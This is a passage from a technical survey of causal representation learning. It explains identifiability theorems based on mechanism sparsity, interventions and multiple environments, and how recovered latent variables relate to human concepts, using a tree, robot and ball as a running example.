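4. If an action targets variable $i$ but not variable $j$, there is now no spare arrow to carry the effect, so true variable $i$ cannot depend on learned coordinate $j$.
5. A continuity argument shows that one reordering works for all values of the latent variables.

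The true number of arrows in step 3 is unknown, but the learner can still meet the condition by finding the graph with the fewest arrows that fits the data perfectly. This works because step 2 shows that no graph with fewer arrows than the true one can fit perfectly.

Lachapelle and colleagues conjectured in the original paper that realistic dynamics are complex enough to have sufficient influence. This is plausible for collisions, where the effect of a push depends on what is in the way, but less so for engineered systems, because designers often make controls linear.

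### Which variables stay mixed

Step 4 gives a rule for determining the result from the graph. True variable $i$ can depend on learned coordinate $j$ only if every action that targets $i$ also targets $j$. Three examples from Lachapelle and colleagues show how the rule works.

If the tree, the robot and the ball each have an action of their own, no variable's set of actions is contained in another's. The learner then recovers all three, regardless of which causal arrows connect them.

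If the only action is the steering command, the robot's position depends on a single learned coordinate, because the command targets only the robot. No action targets the tree or the ball, so the rule doesn't restrict them. The other two learned coordinates may each blend all three positions.

In the third example, one action moves variables 1 and 2, another moves 1 and 3, and a third moves 2 and 3, so no action has a single target. Still, for any two variables, some action moves the first but not the second, so the learner recovers all three. The graph is hardly sparse, with six of nine possible arrows, but the variables can be identified because their patterns of arrows differ.

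Past states supply further patterns. For complete recovery, the graph must satisfy the following criterion for every variable $i$:

$$\Big(\bigcap_{j\in \mathrm{Ch}^z_i} \mathrm{Pa}^z_j\Big)\ \cap\ \Big(\bigcap_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}^z_i} \mathrm{Ch}^z_j\Big)\ \cap\ \Big(\bigcap_{\ell\in \mathrm{Pa}^a_i} \mathrm{Ch}^a_\ell\Big) = \{i\}.$$

$\mathrm{Pa}$ stands for parents, the direct causes of a variable, and $\mathrm{Ch}$ for children, the variables it directly affects. The superscripts $z$ and $a$ mark arrows from past states and from actions. The first bracket contains the variables that affect everything $i$ affects, the second contains the variables that respond to every past state $i$ responds to, and the third contains the variables that every action affecting $i$ also affects. Variable $i$ passes if it is the only variable in all three brackets.

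The criterion is satisfied whenever each variable depends on its own past and no two variables affect each other in both directions. The scene with the tree, the robot and the ball meets this condition, so in principle a learner could separate the three objects using only their dynamics.

Suppose the robot is programmed to follow the ball. This adds an arrow from the ball to the robot, so the two now affect each other. The dynamics still separate the tree, but the robot and the ball can stay mixed together, which is called block recovery. If the steering command is also available and targets only the robot, combining its restrictions with those from the dynamics gives one coordinate that contains only the robot's position. The ball's coordinate may still include some of the robot's position.

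Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien describe a case where partial recovery may be enough. If an object moves in a plane, the theory typically cannot determine which two axes describe its position, but it can typically separate that position from those of other objects. People don't agree on a unique pair of axes either, so a block that contains one object's position may already be a recognisable concept.

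### Sparse dependence on the past

The derivation for past states differentiates a second time with respect to an earlier state instead of an action. An earlier state also passes through $v$, so the Jacobian appears twice:

$$\hat H_{zz} = Dv(z^t)^\top\, H_{zz}\, Dv(z^\tau), \qquad \tau < t.$$

A sparse learned $\hat G^z$ forces zeros into the left side, and the rest of the argument is the same. The result is stronger in one way, because $v$ must be consistent with both the incoming and outgoing arrows of each variable.

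This requires a stronger version of sufficient influence. The matrices $H_{zz}$, taken at points where the earlier and current states are equal, must span a space with one dimension for every arrow in $G^z$. If the dynamics depend only on the previous state and there are no actions, fixing that state leaves just one matrix, so the assumption fails for any graph with more than one arrow. The learner then needs actions, dynamics with a longer memory, or a further assumption about the form of the noise.

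For the last option, Lachapelle and colleagues return to exponential families with a single summary per variable, such as Gaussian variables whose variance never changes. The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues recovers such variables only up to linear remixing, because its final step needs a variance that changes enough. Lachapelle and colleagues argue that such changes would be implausible in a nearly deterministic scene like the one with the robot, and they use sparsity to get past linear remixing instead. The matrix part of $v$ is now the same everywhere, so the learner can compare different past states and doesn't need a longer memory.

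Linear dynamics violate even this weaker assumption, because the same matrix describes the effect of one state on the next at all times. The robot and the ball on a spring have linear dynamics and affect each other, so they violate two conditions. The misleading arrow count in that example is therefore consistent with the theorem.

### Experiments on synthetic data

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data sets of a million examples each. A random neural network turned ten latent variables into twenty observed numbers. In one group of data sets, the latent variables depended only on actions, and in the other, only on the past. The learner was a variational autoencoder with an on/off switch for every possible arrow and a cap on the expected number of arrows. The cap started at its maximum and tightened over the first half of training, to give the network time to adjust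 before it lost arrows.

The main measure was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true variable with a learned coordinate and averages the strength of their correlations. It runs from 0 to 1, and an untrained network scored about 0.37.

The sparse learner reached an MCC of about 1 and made almost no errors in the graph when each action targeted two variables and the assumptions held. When the actions also changed the variance, a case only the 2026 theory covers, the MCC was 0.98 with the sparsity constraint and 0.70 without it. Most competing methods kept nearly all the information about the latent variables but did not separate them.

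With linear action effects, which violate sufficient influence, sparsity still raised the MCC from 0.62 to 0.86. The identifiable variational autoencoder, which is given the actions but doesn't use sparsity, scored 0.61. With linear dependence on the past, sparsity did not help, and two methods designed for time series scored higher, at 0.66 and 0.71. So the assumption matters in practice, but breaking it does much more damage with linear dependence on the past than with linear action effects.

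Another experiment varied the density of the graph. The results for random graphs from ten actions to ten variables were:

| Chance of each arrow | MCC without sparsity | MCC with sparsity | Wrongly learned arrows | Links that the theory allows in $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0% | 45.0 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1% | 25.8 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 6% | 15.8 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 | 14% | 15.8 |
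| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 21% | 45.0 |

The last column gives the average number of pairs in which a true variable may depend on a learned coordinate, on a scale from 10 (complete recovery) to 100 (no restriction). The column is symmetric because of the rule for actions. If each arrow is present with probability $p$, a given action separates variable $i$ from variable $j$ with probability $p(1-p)$, so the expected number of links is $10 + 90\,(1-p(1-p))^{10}$. This is smallest when half the arrows are present. It is larger when there are very few arrows, because some variables have no action, and when there are very many, because most variables share the same actions.

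According to the theory, graphs with 40% and 60% of the arrows should therefore be equally good. The score was probably lower at 60% because the learned graph had more mistakes. Results differed for graphs over past states, because every variable in them depended on its own past. There the MCC with sparsity was 1.00 when each of the other arrows had a 10% chance of being present, 0.99 at 20% and 0.82 at 40%. Almost complete recovery was still theoretically possible at 40%, but the learner got 27% of the arrows wrong.

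For graphs that fail the criterion, Lachapelle and colleagues used a score that penalizes only the mixing the theory rules out. It came close to 1 at some sparsity level on all four data sets of this kind, while the MCC stayed well below 1. The learners separated the groups of variables as the theory predicted, but variables within each group remained mixed.

These numbers come from conditions that somewhat favour the method. In the random-graph experiment and in the comparisons with and without sparsity, the learner was given the true number of arrows as its cap. Lachapelle and colleagues also tried choosing the cap without labels, by finding the value at which separately trained networks agreed most. This usually gave a reasonable value, but not always the best one. The learner was also given the true number of latent variables, and none of the data were pictures.

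### Sparsity in the mixing function

The same reasoning works if the sparse connections run from latent variables to pixels. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, who credit the 2021 theory for part of their proof technique, call this structural sparsity. Let $F_i$ be the set of latent variables that can ever change observed number $i$. Their condition is that every latent variable $k$ has some set $C_k$ of observed numbers for which

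$$\bigcap_{i \in C_k} F_i = \{k\}.$$

Some group of pixels must have only the robot in common. The learner then looks for the mixing function with the fewest connections.

The Jacobian of the learned mixing function equals that of the true one multiplied by $Dv$, so blending the variables tends to add connections. If one pixel responds only to the robot and another only to the ball, the true model has two connections and the 45-degree rotation has four. This difference in sparsity makes it possible to separate even linear mixtures of Gaussian variables, which researchers had considered hopeless. But if two sensors register $r+b$ and $b-r$, the blended variables give the sparser model, which is the sum-and-difference problem in a new form.

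This approach needs neither actions nor a time series, but Zheng and colleagues assume that the latent variables are independent of one another and, in their main theorem, that there are exactly as many observed variables as latent ones. Images of a robot pushing a ball violate both assumptions, because the ball's position depends on the robot's and an image has far more pixels than there are latent variables.

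Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, relax both assumptions. They prove component-wise recovery when there are more observed numbers than latent variables. They argue that extra pixels make the sparsity condition easier to satisfy, because a small group of pixels is enough to single out each variable. They also allow some latent variables to depend on one another if an observed label, such as the environment, changes their distribution enough. With $n$ such variables, the label needs at least $n+1$ values. The learner can then separate the dependent variables from the rest as a block, and it can recover the independent ones individually if their connections are sparse enough.

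Moving objects are still a poor fit for structural sparsity. A variable counts as connected to a pixel if it affects that pixel in any possible scene. If the robot and the ball can both reach every part of the frame, every pixel depends on both, and no group of pixels singles out either one. Lighting is a worse case because, if it affects every pixel, it belongs to every $F_i$ and the condition fails for all the other variables. Zheng and Zhang note that one such variable removes the 2022 theorem's guarantee for all of them. Such pixels are not a problem for mechanism sparsity, which places no sparsity requirement on the mixing function.

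### Do the premises hold?

The argument also assumes that variables don't affect each other within a single time step. If the robot could move the ball within one step, the robot's new position would also appear in the ball's term, and a missing arrow would no longer guarantee a zero in $H$. Lachapelle and colleagues argue that causal effects cannot travel faster than light, so the assumption is reasonable if the frames are close enough together, but they accept that slow sampling can break it. Ordinary video may well be too slow for a collision that lasts a few milliseconds. In 2023, Phillip Lippe and colleagues proved a result that allows effects within a time step, but their learner must be told which variables each intervention targets.

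Faster sampling would not help when one concept is defined in terms of others. Whether the robot is touching the ball depends on their positions at the same instant, however short the interval between frames. A learner of this type could recover the two positions, and contact could then be computed from them, but it could not recover all three as separate latent variables.

The theory assumes **an invertible mixing function**, and a ball hidden behind the tree violates this assumption. Lachapelle and colleagues suggest that earlier frames could show roughly where the ball went, but they leave the proof to future work. The theory also requires the mixing function to be smooth, which they regard as a technicality. Their experiments used piecewise linear mixing functions, which have kinks, without trouble.

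The theorem applies whether the true graph is sparse or dense, and it predicts which variables will stay mixed. In a dense graph, that can be all of them. For example, if every action targets every variable, the rule for actions excludes no mixing.

The more serious worry is that physical contact works in both directions, so when the robot pushes the ball, the ball pushes back. Leaving out the arrow from the ball to the robot is a good approximation if the robot is much heavier, but not for two billiard balls. If two billiard balls are alone on a table, each can move the other, and sparse dynamics cannot separate them. This is true even if they hardly ever touch, because an arrow counts even if it is active only once in a thousand frames. Lachapelle and colleagues propose to study "contextual sparsity", in which objects interact only in particular situations, but do not yet have a theorem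 for it.

Actions can get around this problem. If an agent can push each ball separately, the action arrows identify both balls even when the arrows between them run in both directions. The guarantee then depends more on whether the agent's actions affect different objects in different ways than on how sparsely the world is connected.

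## Independent mechanisms and interventional data

An agent's actions can distinguish the robot from the ball because they affect different mechanisms. A change in the surroundings, such as a new floor or a heavier ball, can do the same if it affects only some mechanisms. Whether a change is limited in this way depends on what Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

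The principle has two parts. Changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both. Variables can still depend on each other when their mechanisms are independent. For example, the ball's position can depend heavily on the robot's. To make the second part precise, Schölkopf and colleagues treat each mechanism as a string of bits. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their strings together saves no space over compressing them separately.

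If mechanisms can change separately, a small change in the data should usually come from changes in only a few of them. This is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. It doesn't follow strictly from the principle of independent mechanisms, since ice on the ground changes the mechanisms of both the robot and the ball. Perry and colleagues stress that it is an unproven hypothesis about causal systems and is hard to verify. They also suggest that it depends on the level of description. In a model built from the microscopic laws of physics, no mechanism shifts, while in a very coarse model every mechanism may shift because many influences are left out. They expect sparse shifts at levels between these two.

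The choice of variables therefore partly determines whether shifts are sparse. If the model has an extra variable for the floor's friction, ice changes one mechanism instead of two. But most theorems in this area assume the learner can determine every variable from the image, and friction may not be visible.

The principle is less plausible when someone has tuned the parts of a system to fit one another. If an engineer sets the robot's motor power to suit the floor, the motor power carries information about the floor. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so there is less reason to expect independent mechanisms among a network's activations than among objects in front of a camera.

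### Which way the arrow points

For now, assume the learner observes the positions directly. On an ordinary day, the robot's position $r$ has variance 1, and the ball's position is $b = r + \text{noise}$, where the noise also has variance 1. The learner can factorise the joint distribution correctly, as $P(r)\,P(b \mid r)$, or wrongly, as $P(b)\,P(r \mid b)$. With Gaussian variables, both versions fit that day's data perfectly. Conditions change on three other days. On the first, the robot roams more widely. On the second, a rough floor halves the robot's effect on the ball. On the third, both changes occur.

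| Day | $P(r)$: variance | $P(b \mid r)$: slope, noise variance | $P(b)$: variance | $P(r \mid b)$: slope, noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Robot roams more | 4 | 1, 1 | 5 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Rough floor | 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1.25 | 0.4, 0.8 |
| Both | 4 | 0.5, 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |

When one mechanism changes, only one term changes in the correct factorisation, but both terms change in the wrong one. A learner that penalises changes will therefore select the factorisation in which the robot moves the ball.

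Perry and colleagues prove this for any two variables by treating the environment as a third variable, $E$. If the robot's mechanism changes, $E$ has an arrow to the robot and affects the ball through it, so $P(b)$ changes. The arrow also keeps the robot dependent on $E$ when the ball's position is known, so $P(r \mid b)$ changes. If the ball's mechanism changes, $E$ has an arrow to the ball, so $P(b)$ changes. $P(r \mid b)$ changes too, because $E$ and the robot are both causes of the ball, and two causes generally become dependent once their common effect is known.

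The proof assumes faithfulness, which here means that effects never cancel exactly. The last row of the table violates this assumption. Both true mechanisms have changed, but the ball's variance happens to be 2 again, so only one term changes in the wrong factorisation, and counting changes would favour it. If the robot's variance had risen to 3 instead of 4, both terms would have changed in both factorisations, so the counts would have been equal.

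When many mechanisms shift at once, the learner usually can't infer causal direction by comparing environments. Perry and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing environments two at a time. Over a long series of environments, every mechanism may change at some point, so a method that pools all the data finds changes in every mechanism, even if any two environments differ in only one.

They also give a lower bound on the chance of finding the true graph. For two variables, if each mechanism has a 50% chance of differing between any two environments, the bound guarantees 95% success with 26 environments. If the chance is 10% or 90%, the same guarantee takes 80. The bound is conservative, but it shows that very rare changes are as unhelpful as very frequent ones.

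### Exchangeable data

Exchangeability makes the idea of an environment precise. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering them does not change its probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same distribution as one generated by first drawing a hidden parameter and then drawing each observation independently given that parameter. In the example, the parameter could be how widely the robot roams, which stays fixed for a day and differs between days.

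*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* builds on a causal version of the theorem by Siyuan Guo and colleagues. If $x$ causes $y$, the probability of $n$ pairs is

$$P(x^1,y^1,\dots,x^n,y^n) = \Big[\int p(\theta)\prod_{i} p(x^i \mid \theta)\,d\theta\Big]\;\Big[\int p(\psi)\prod_{i} p(y^i \mid x^i,\psi)\,d\psi\Big].$$

The parameter $\theta$ controls the cause, and $\psi$ controls how the effect responds to it. The two parameters are statistically independent, which expresses the principle of independent mechanisms in terms of probability.

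This makes the direction testable. Once the robot's past positions are known, the ball's past positions do not help predict where the robot will be next. But the robot's past positions can help predict the ball's next position even when the ball's past positions are known, because the two together show how the ball is responding to the robot that day. Guo and colleagues let both parameters vary between environments. The later paper proves that the direction can be identified if only one of them varies. If neither does, all the data come from one distribution, so the direction remains ambiguous.

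### Kinds of intervention

If the learner sees only images instead of the positions, it has to find the variables as well as the causal arrow, and the kind of intervention matters more. Komanduri and colleagues define a perfect intervention as one that removes a variable's dependence on its causes, though the variable may still be random. Perfect interventions include hard interventions, such as bolting the ball down, and also placing the ball at a spot chosen by rolling dice. Soft interventions can keep the variable's dependence on its causes.

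A single-target intervention changes one mechanism, and a multi-target intervention changes several. If the targets are unknown, the learner knows which environment each image comes from but not which mechanisms changed there. Some theorems instead use counterfactual pairs, two views of the same scene with and without an intervention, where the rest of the noise stays the same. Such pairs are hard to obtain because nobody can rerun the same moment with one thing changed.

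Soft interventions can leave the choice of variables open. Take $b = r + \text{noise}$ again, and let $g = b - r$ be the gap between the robot and the ball. The gap equals the noise, so a model of $r$ and $g$ has no arrows. Suppose that in some environments the robot roams more widely, and in others a gusty wind makes the ball's motion noisier. In both models, each change alters the mechanism of one variable, so the models fit equally well. A sparsity prior would favor the robot and the gap because that model has fewer arrows.

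*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for linear Gaussian latent variables, any causal graph is compatible with the data if every intervention changes only the noise of its target.

Placing the ball at random resolves the ambiguity. The ball's position no longer depends on the robot's position, but the gap between them does, so the model without arrows fails in that environment.

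### How an intervention isolates a variable

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) shows that perfect interventions can identify hidden variables without assuming a particular formula for the mixing function or the mechanisms. The proof for two variables compares data from an ordinary environment with data from one perfect intervention on each variable.

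Suppose someone takes over the robot and changes the distribution of its position from $p(r)$ to $\tilde p(r)$. The ball still responds to the robot as before. The difference between the log-densities in the two environments is

$$\big[\log \tilde p(r) + \log p(b \mid r)\big] - \big[\log p(r) + \log p(b \mid r)\big] = \log \tilde p(r) - \log p(r).$$

The ball's mechanism cancels. The learner receives images instead of positions, so the density of each image also contains a factor for how much the mixing function, here the camera, stretches or compresses space. The camera is the same in both environments, so this factor also cancels. The learner can therefore compute, from images alone, a quantity that depends only on the robot's position.

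For example, if the robot's position $r$ is Gaussian with variance 1 and the intervention raises its mean from 0 to 1, the difference in log density is exactly $r - \tfrac12$. An ideal classifier that tells the two sets of images apart would have to compute the robot's position.

The rest of the proof shows that any other model that fits must use the same variables:

1. Let the learned coordinates be $z_1$ and $z_2$, with distributions $q$, and suppose the learner attributes the intervention on the robot to $z_1$. Its model must give the same difference, so $\log \tilde q(z_1) - \log q(z_1) = \log \tilde p(r) - \log p(r)$, where $r$ may depend on both coordinates.
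2. Differentiate both sides with respect to $z_2$. The left side becomes zero. The right side becomes the slope of $\log \tilde p(r) - \log p(r)$ multiplied by $\partial r/\partial z_2$.
3. If that slope is never zero, $\partial r/\partial z_2$ must be zero everywhere, so the robot's position depends only on $z_1$.
4. In the environment with the perfect intervention on the ball, the ball's distribution is the same wherever the robot is, and the distribution of $z_2$ is the same for every $z_1$. For each fixed $z_1$, the map from $z_2$ to $b$ must therefore turn one fixed distribution into another. A smooth invertible map between two numbers can do this only by matching percentiles, in the same or the reverse order, so the map cannot vary with $z_1$.
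5. Each position now depends on one learned coordinate, which is component-wise recovery. Faithfulness then determines whether there is an arrow.

Step 4 fails for soft interventions, where the ball's distribution still depends on the robot. The way percentiles match can then depend on the robot too, so the ball's coordinate can also depend on the robot's position.

Step 3 depends on how the intervention changes the distribution. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian variable works. If the variance instead rises from 1 to 4 and the mean stays at 0, the difference in log-densities is $\tfrac38 r^2 - \log 2$, which has zero slope at $r=0$. The difference is also the same at $r$ and $-r$, so on its own it doesn't show which side the robot is on.

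The proof must also exclude a learner that attributes the intervention on the robot to $z_2$ and the one on the ball to $z_1$. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do this with a genericity condition, which rules out exact coincidences between the ordinary mechanisms and the changed ones. With more variables, the number of wrong assignments grows quickly, reaching 3,628,799 for ten variables. Their general theorem avoids the problem by requiring two different perfect interventions on each variable and a learner that knows which two environments intervene on the same variable. They conjecture that one intervention per variable is enough.

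They tested the two-variable case on 50 randomly generated processes, training a separate model for each choice of graph and targets. Only the model with the correct graph and targets reached an MCC near 1, and in most cases it also assigned the highest probability to held-out data. Held-out data from a single environment could not distinguish the two models in the spring example, but data from several environments can, because a wrong model has to fit all of them with the same mixing function.

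Buchholz and colleagues built a training method from the comparison of log-densities. Their network learns to distinguish ordinary samples from samples after an intervention, and its last layer has the form that a linear Gaussian causal model implies. On rendered images of two, five and ten balls, with interventions that shifted the mean, the method reached an MCC of 0.87, 0.94 and 0.89, while a variational autoencoder scored between 0.19 and 0.31. In a simpler test with linear mixing, where interventions changed only the variance, a nonlinear network scored 0.05. The variables were identifiable in theory, but training often failed to find the best solution.

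### What the theorems require

Other groups proved related theorems in 2022 and 2023. Johann Brehmer and colleagues used counterfactual pairs. Chandler Squires and colleagues assumed linear mixing and linear mechanisms. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues allowed polynomial mixing. Burak Varıcı and colleagues combined linear mixing with nonlinear mechanisms and compared the gradients of the log-densities across environments.

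Phillip Lippe and colleagues developed CITRIS, which learns causal variables from sequences in which the intervention targets are known. Each variable can have several dimensions. For example, "the ball" might include both a position and a colour. If interventions only ever move the ball, nothing in the data shows that the colour belongs to it. CITRIS recovers what they call the minimal causal variable, the part of a variable whose behaviour depends on whether an intervention targets it. In this example, that part is the ball's position. How much of a familiar concept the learner recovers therefore depends on the available interventions.

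The table compares the main theorems for $n$ latent variables. All of them assume that the mixing function loses no information.

| Theorem | Mixing function | Causal model | Data required | Grade of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues (2022) | Any smooth function | Any smooth mechanisms | Counterfactual pairs covering a perfect intervention on each variable; unknown targets | Component-wise |
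| Lippe and colleagues, CITRIS (2022) | Any | Any, with effects only across time steps | Sequences with known targets, possibly several at once | One block per variable, containing its minimal causal variable |
| Squires and colleagues (2023) | Linear | Linear | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per variable; unknown targets | Component-wise |
| Ahuja and colleagues (2023) | Polynomial | Nonlinear, with conditions on the range of values | Ordinary data and one intervention per variable that fixes its value | Component-wise |
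| Varıcı and colleagues (2023) | Linear | Nonlinear | Ordinary data and one intervention per variable | Component-wise if perfect; if soft, variables can stay mixed with some of their causes |
| Buchholz and colleagues (2023) | Any smooth function | Linear Gaussian | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per variable; unknown targets | Component-wise |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) | Any smooth function | Any smooth mechanisms | Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs; for $n=2$, ordinary data and one per variable | Component-wise |

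Buchholz and colleagues need half as many interventions as von Kügelgen and colleagues and don't need to know which interventions are paired, but they assume that the latent variables are Gaussian and depend on each other linearly. When the interventions are soft and do more than change the noise, Buchholz and colleagues can recover which latent variables are ancestors of which, but not the variables themselves.

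Interventional data can provide at most component-wise recovery. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if someone relabels the values of each variable, every intervention on the original variables has an equally sparse counterpart on the relabelled ones that produces the same images. An engineer therefore can't tell from the recovered variables how many centimetres a push will move the ball. But the strength of each causal influence, measured by how much the joint distribution changes when its arrow is cut, is the same in every equivalent model.

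### Fewer environments and less controlled ones

Intervening on each variable separately is difficult in a scene with hundreds of variables. If each intervention has a single target, the number of environments must grow in proportion to the number of variables, $n$, even with linear mixing. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, reduce the number of environments to roughly $\log n$ by using multi-target interventions with unknown targets.

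Five environments are enough for ten variables. There are ten ways to choose two environments out of five, so each variable can receive interventions in a different pair, which gives each environment four targets. For any two variables, some environment targets the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. The same pattern separates variables under mechanism sparsity. Ten environments are enough for 252 variables, because there are 252 ways to choose five environments out of ten.

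The method works because the interventions hold their targets constant. In an environment where the ball doesn't move, the observed data don't vary along its direction. That direction is present in the variation of every environment where the ball does move, and no other variable's direction is common to all of them. The learner finds the ball's direction by intersecting the directions of variation across those environments. Recovering the causal graph also requires ordinary data recorded at two noise levels.

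Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the estimated mixing function. This bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as much data. An earlier bound by Emre Acartürk and colleagues, for single-target interventions, shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root, so halving it takes sixteen times as much.

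These results cover only linear mixing and linear mechanisms, but camera images depend nonlinearly on positions. Extending the results may be difficult, because Buchholz and colleagues show that their theorem for nonlinear mixing fails if interventions set their targets to constant values.

*Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) does not require controlled interventions. Any number of mechanisms can change at once, through any soft or perfect intervention, provided that they change in sufficiently varied ways. The method selects the model whose Markov network has the fewest links. This network links two variables if they remain dependent when all the others are known, so its links have no direction.

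The learner recovers the network exactly, but a variable can stay mixed with a neighbour that is linked to all of the variable's other neighbours. Suppose that, within a single image, the tree affects the robot and the ball, and the robot affects the ball. All three are linked to each other, so the theorem allows them to stay mixed.

In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) also recover the directions of the arrows. They assume that each variable equals a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that these functions are not linear in every environment. A variable can then stay mixed only with a cause that also directly affects everything the variable directly affects. In the same scene, the tree's coordinate would contain only the tree's position, but the robot's could still contain the tree's position as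 well as its own, and the ball's could contain all three. Their experimental results, with three latent variables, matched the theorem.

This freedom requires more environments. Zhang and colleagues need at least $2n + e + 1$, where $e$ is the number of links in the network. Ng and colleagues need at least $3n + 3e + t - 2s + 1$, where $t$ is the number of triangles in the network and $s$ is the number of variables that affect no others. For a chain of ten variables, each affecting only the next, the requirements are:

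| Theorem | Environments | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues | 11 | Nothing |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | 20 | Nothing |
| Lee and colleagues | 5, plus ordinary data at two noise levels | Nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 | The first and last variables, each with its neighbour |
| Ng and colleagues | 56 | The last variable, with its cause |

If every variable in the system were linked to every other, Zhang and colleagues would need 66 environments and Ng and colleagues about 280.

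### Do interventions presuppose the variables?

This approach risks being circular. To change only the ball's mechanism, an experimenter apparently has to know already that the ball is a variable, and so has less need for a method for discovering it.

The theorems that allow unknown intervention targets answer part of this objection. A technician can turn an unlabelled knob on the robot without knowing what it controls. If each knob alters one mechanism, the learner of Buchholz and colleagues can work out both the variables and which knob affects which variable. The general theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues relies on more prior knowledge than it first appears to, because Ng and colleagues prove that, for single-target interventions, knowing which environments share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from the variables' names.

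But someone still has to produce environments that change the right mechanisms one at a time. If one intervention moves the robot and the ball together and another moves them apart, a learner relying on a single-target theorem will recover the sum and difference of their positions, just as it would with the sparsity prior. The learner doesn't need to know the variables in advance, but the interventions determine which variables it finds.

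The results for general environments weaken this dependence, since they don't require each environment to have a single target. But they need stronger assumptions about the mechanisms or guarantee less complete recovery, and they need many more environments.

An agent can also use its own actions to avoid this circularity. It knows which command it sent, so it can label its data without knowing which variables the command affects, and under mechanism sparsity a command may have several targets. However, a push is usually a soft intervention, because the ball's next position still depends on its previous one. The agent's reasons for acting can also mislead the learner. If the agent pushes only when the robot is touching the ball, frames with a push differ from other frames even before the push has any effect. The learner has to account for the earlier state, or the agent has to choose some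 of its commands at random.

It also isn't obvious which actions count as interventions on which variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) points out that interventions are part of the mathematical model, while the model's predictions concern actions in the world. The model makes testable predictions only once someone specifies which actions correspond to which interventions. If a push counted as an intervention on the ball whenever its result agreed with the model, no push could contradict the model.

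Jørgensen and colleagues analyse several non-circular alternatives. One simple safeguard is to fix the correspondence before looking at the results, for example by stating that a certain command changes only one mechanism. The data can then refute a model in which that command changes two. But if the command always moves the robot and the ball by the same amount, the data will refute the model that uses their separate positions.

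## When a recovered variable counts as a human concept

Suppose that a theorem's conditions hold and a learner has recovered the positions of the tree, the robot and the ball, one per coordinate. An engineer can read the result only if three more things are true:

1. The variables that generated the images are ones the engineer already thinks in.
2. The scale of each learned coordinate is simple enough that the engineer can tell what a rise in it means.
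3. The engineer can find out which coordinate is which.

Most work on CRL assumes the first of these. Joshi and colleagues explain that researchers treat the underlying variables as causal because people can imagine intervening on them. That is reasonable for robots and balls. The standard test data seem to support the assumption too, but only because programmers chose the variables, which nobody did for a video of a street. For example, dSprites is a set of images of white shapes on a black background. Its variables are shape, size, rotation and position because its makers wrote a renderer with those settings.

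*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives reasons to doubt the assumption. Some wavelengths of light help generate an image, yet a colour-blind observer can't tell them apart. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them. They recognise the apple's redness instead, which on this account is not a cause of its appearance.

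### Alignment as name transfer

Marconato and colleagues model two observers of the same image. The machine turns the image into its own variables, and the person turns it into concepts, which are by definition things that person can understand and name. Concepts therefore differ between people. For example, "intraepithelial" is a concept for a doctor but not for the many patients who don't understand the word. A machine's variables are aligned with a person's vocabulary if the person can apply their names for concepts to those variables without changing what the names mean.

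The paper describes this as a game in which a person has a knob for each concept and a display of the machine's variables. Turning the knob for the ball's position moves the ball. If one variable on the display responds predictably, the person can call it "ball position".

Formally, each machine variable $M_j$ must have the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(H_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big),$$

where $H_{\pi(j)}$ is the one human concept that $M_j$ tracks and $N_j$ is independent noise. Alignment has two conditions. While that concept stays fixed, changes to the other concepts must leave $M_j$ alone. And as the concept increases, the average value of $M_j$ must either always rise or always fall. Several machine variables may track the same concept, as when one gives a temperature in Celsius and another gives it in Fahrenheit.

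Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement as they define it. Disentanglement alone is not enough for a variable to count as a human concept, because a variable could depend only on the ball's position and still assign unrelated values to neighbouring positions. Their definition even allows the variable to lose information about the position.

CRL theorems usually guarantee more than this. Component-wise recovery requires the relabelling to be invertible, and a continuous invertible function of a single number is either always increasing or always decreasing. So for a continuous variable such as the ball's position, the second condition holds automatically, provided that the true variable is the person's concept. The condition is not guaranteed for categories, which a learner may number in any order, or for concepts with several dimensions.

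Marconato and colleagues define block alignment for concepts with several dimensions. It requires block recovery with the person's concepts as the true variables, and a translation the person can work out mentally. A proof can't show whether a person can do this, so they suggest user studies. Rotating and rescaling the axes of an object's position would be easy to follow, but an invertible map that bends the plane might not be. A group that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would also be hard to name.

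An engineer can have the correct names for a machine's variables and still be wrong about which ones affect which. Heating metal changes its colour, so when the person turns the temperature knob, the machine's variables for temperature and colour should both respond. But the game tests only what happens when the person changes the world. The machine's causal model might have no arrow from temperature to colour, and then raising its temperature variable directly would leave its colour variable unchanged. Ruling this out requires a stronger property called causal abstraction, which means that matching interventions on the person's model and the machine's model have matching results.

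### Concept leakage

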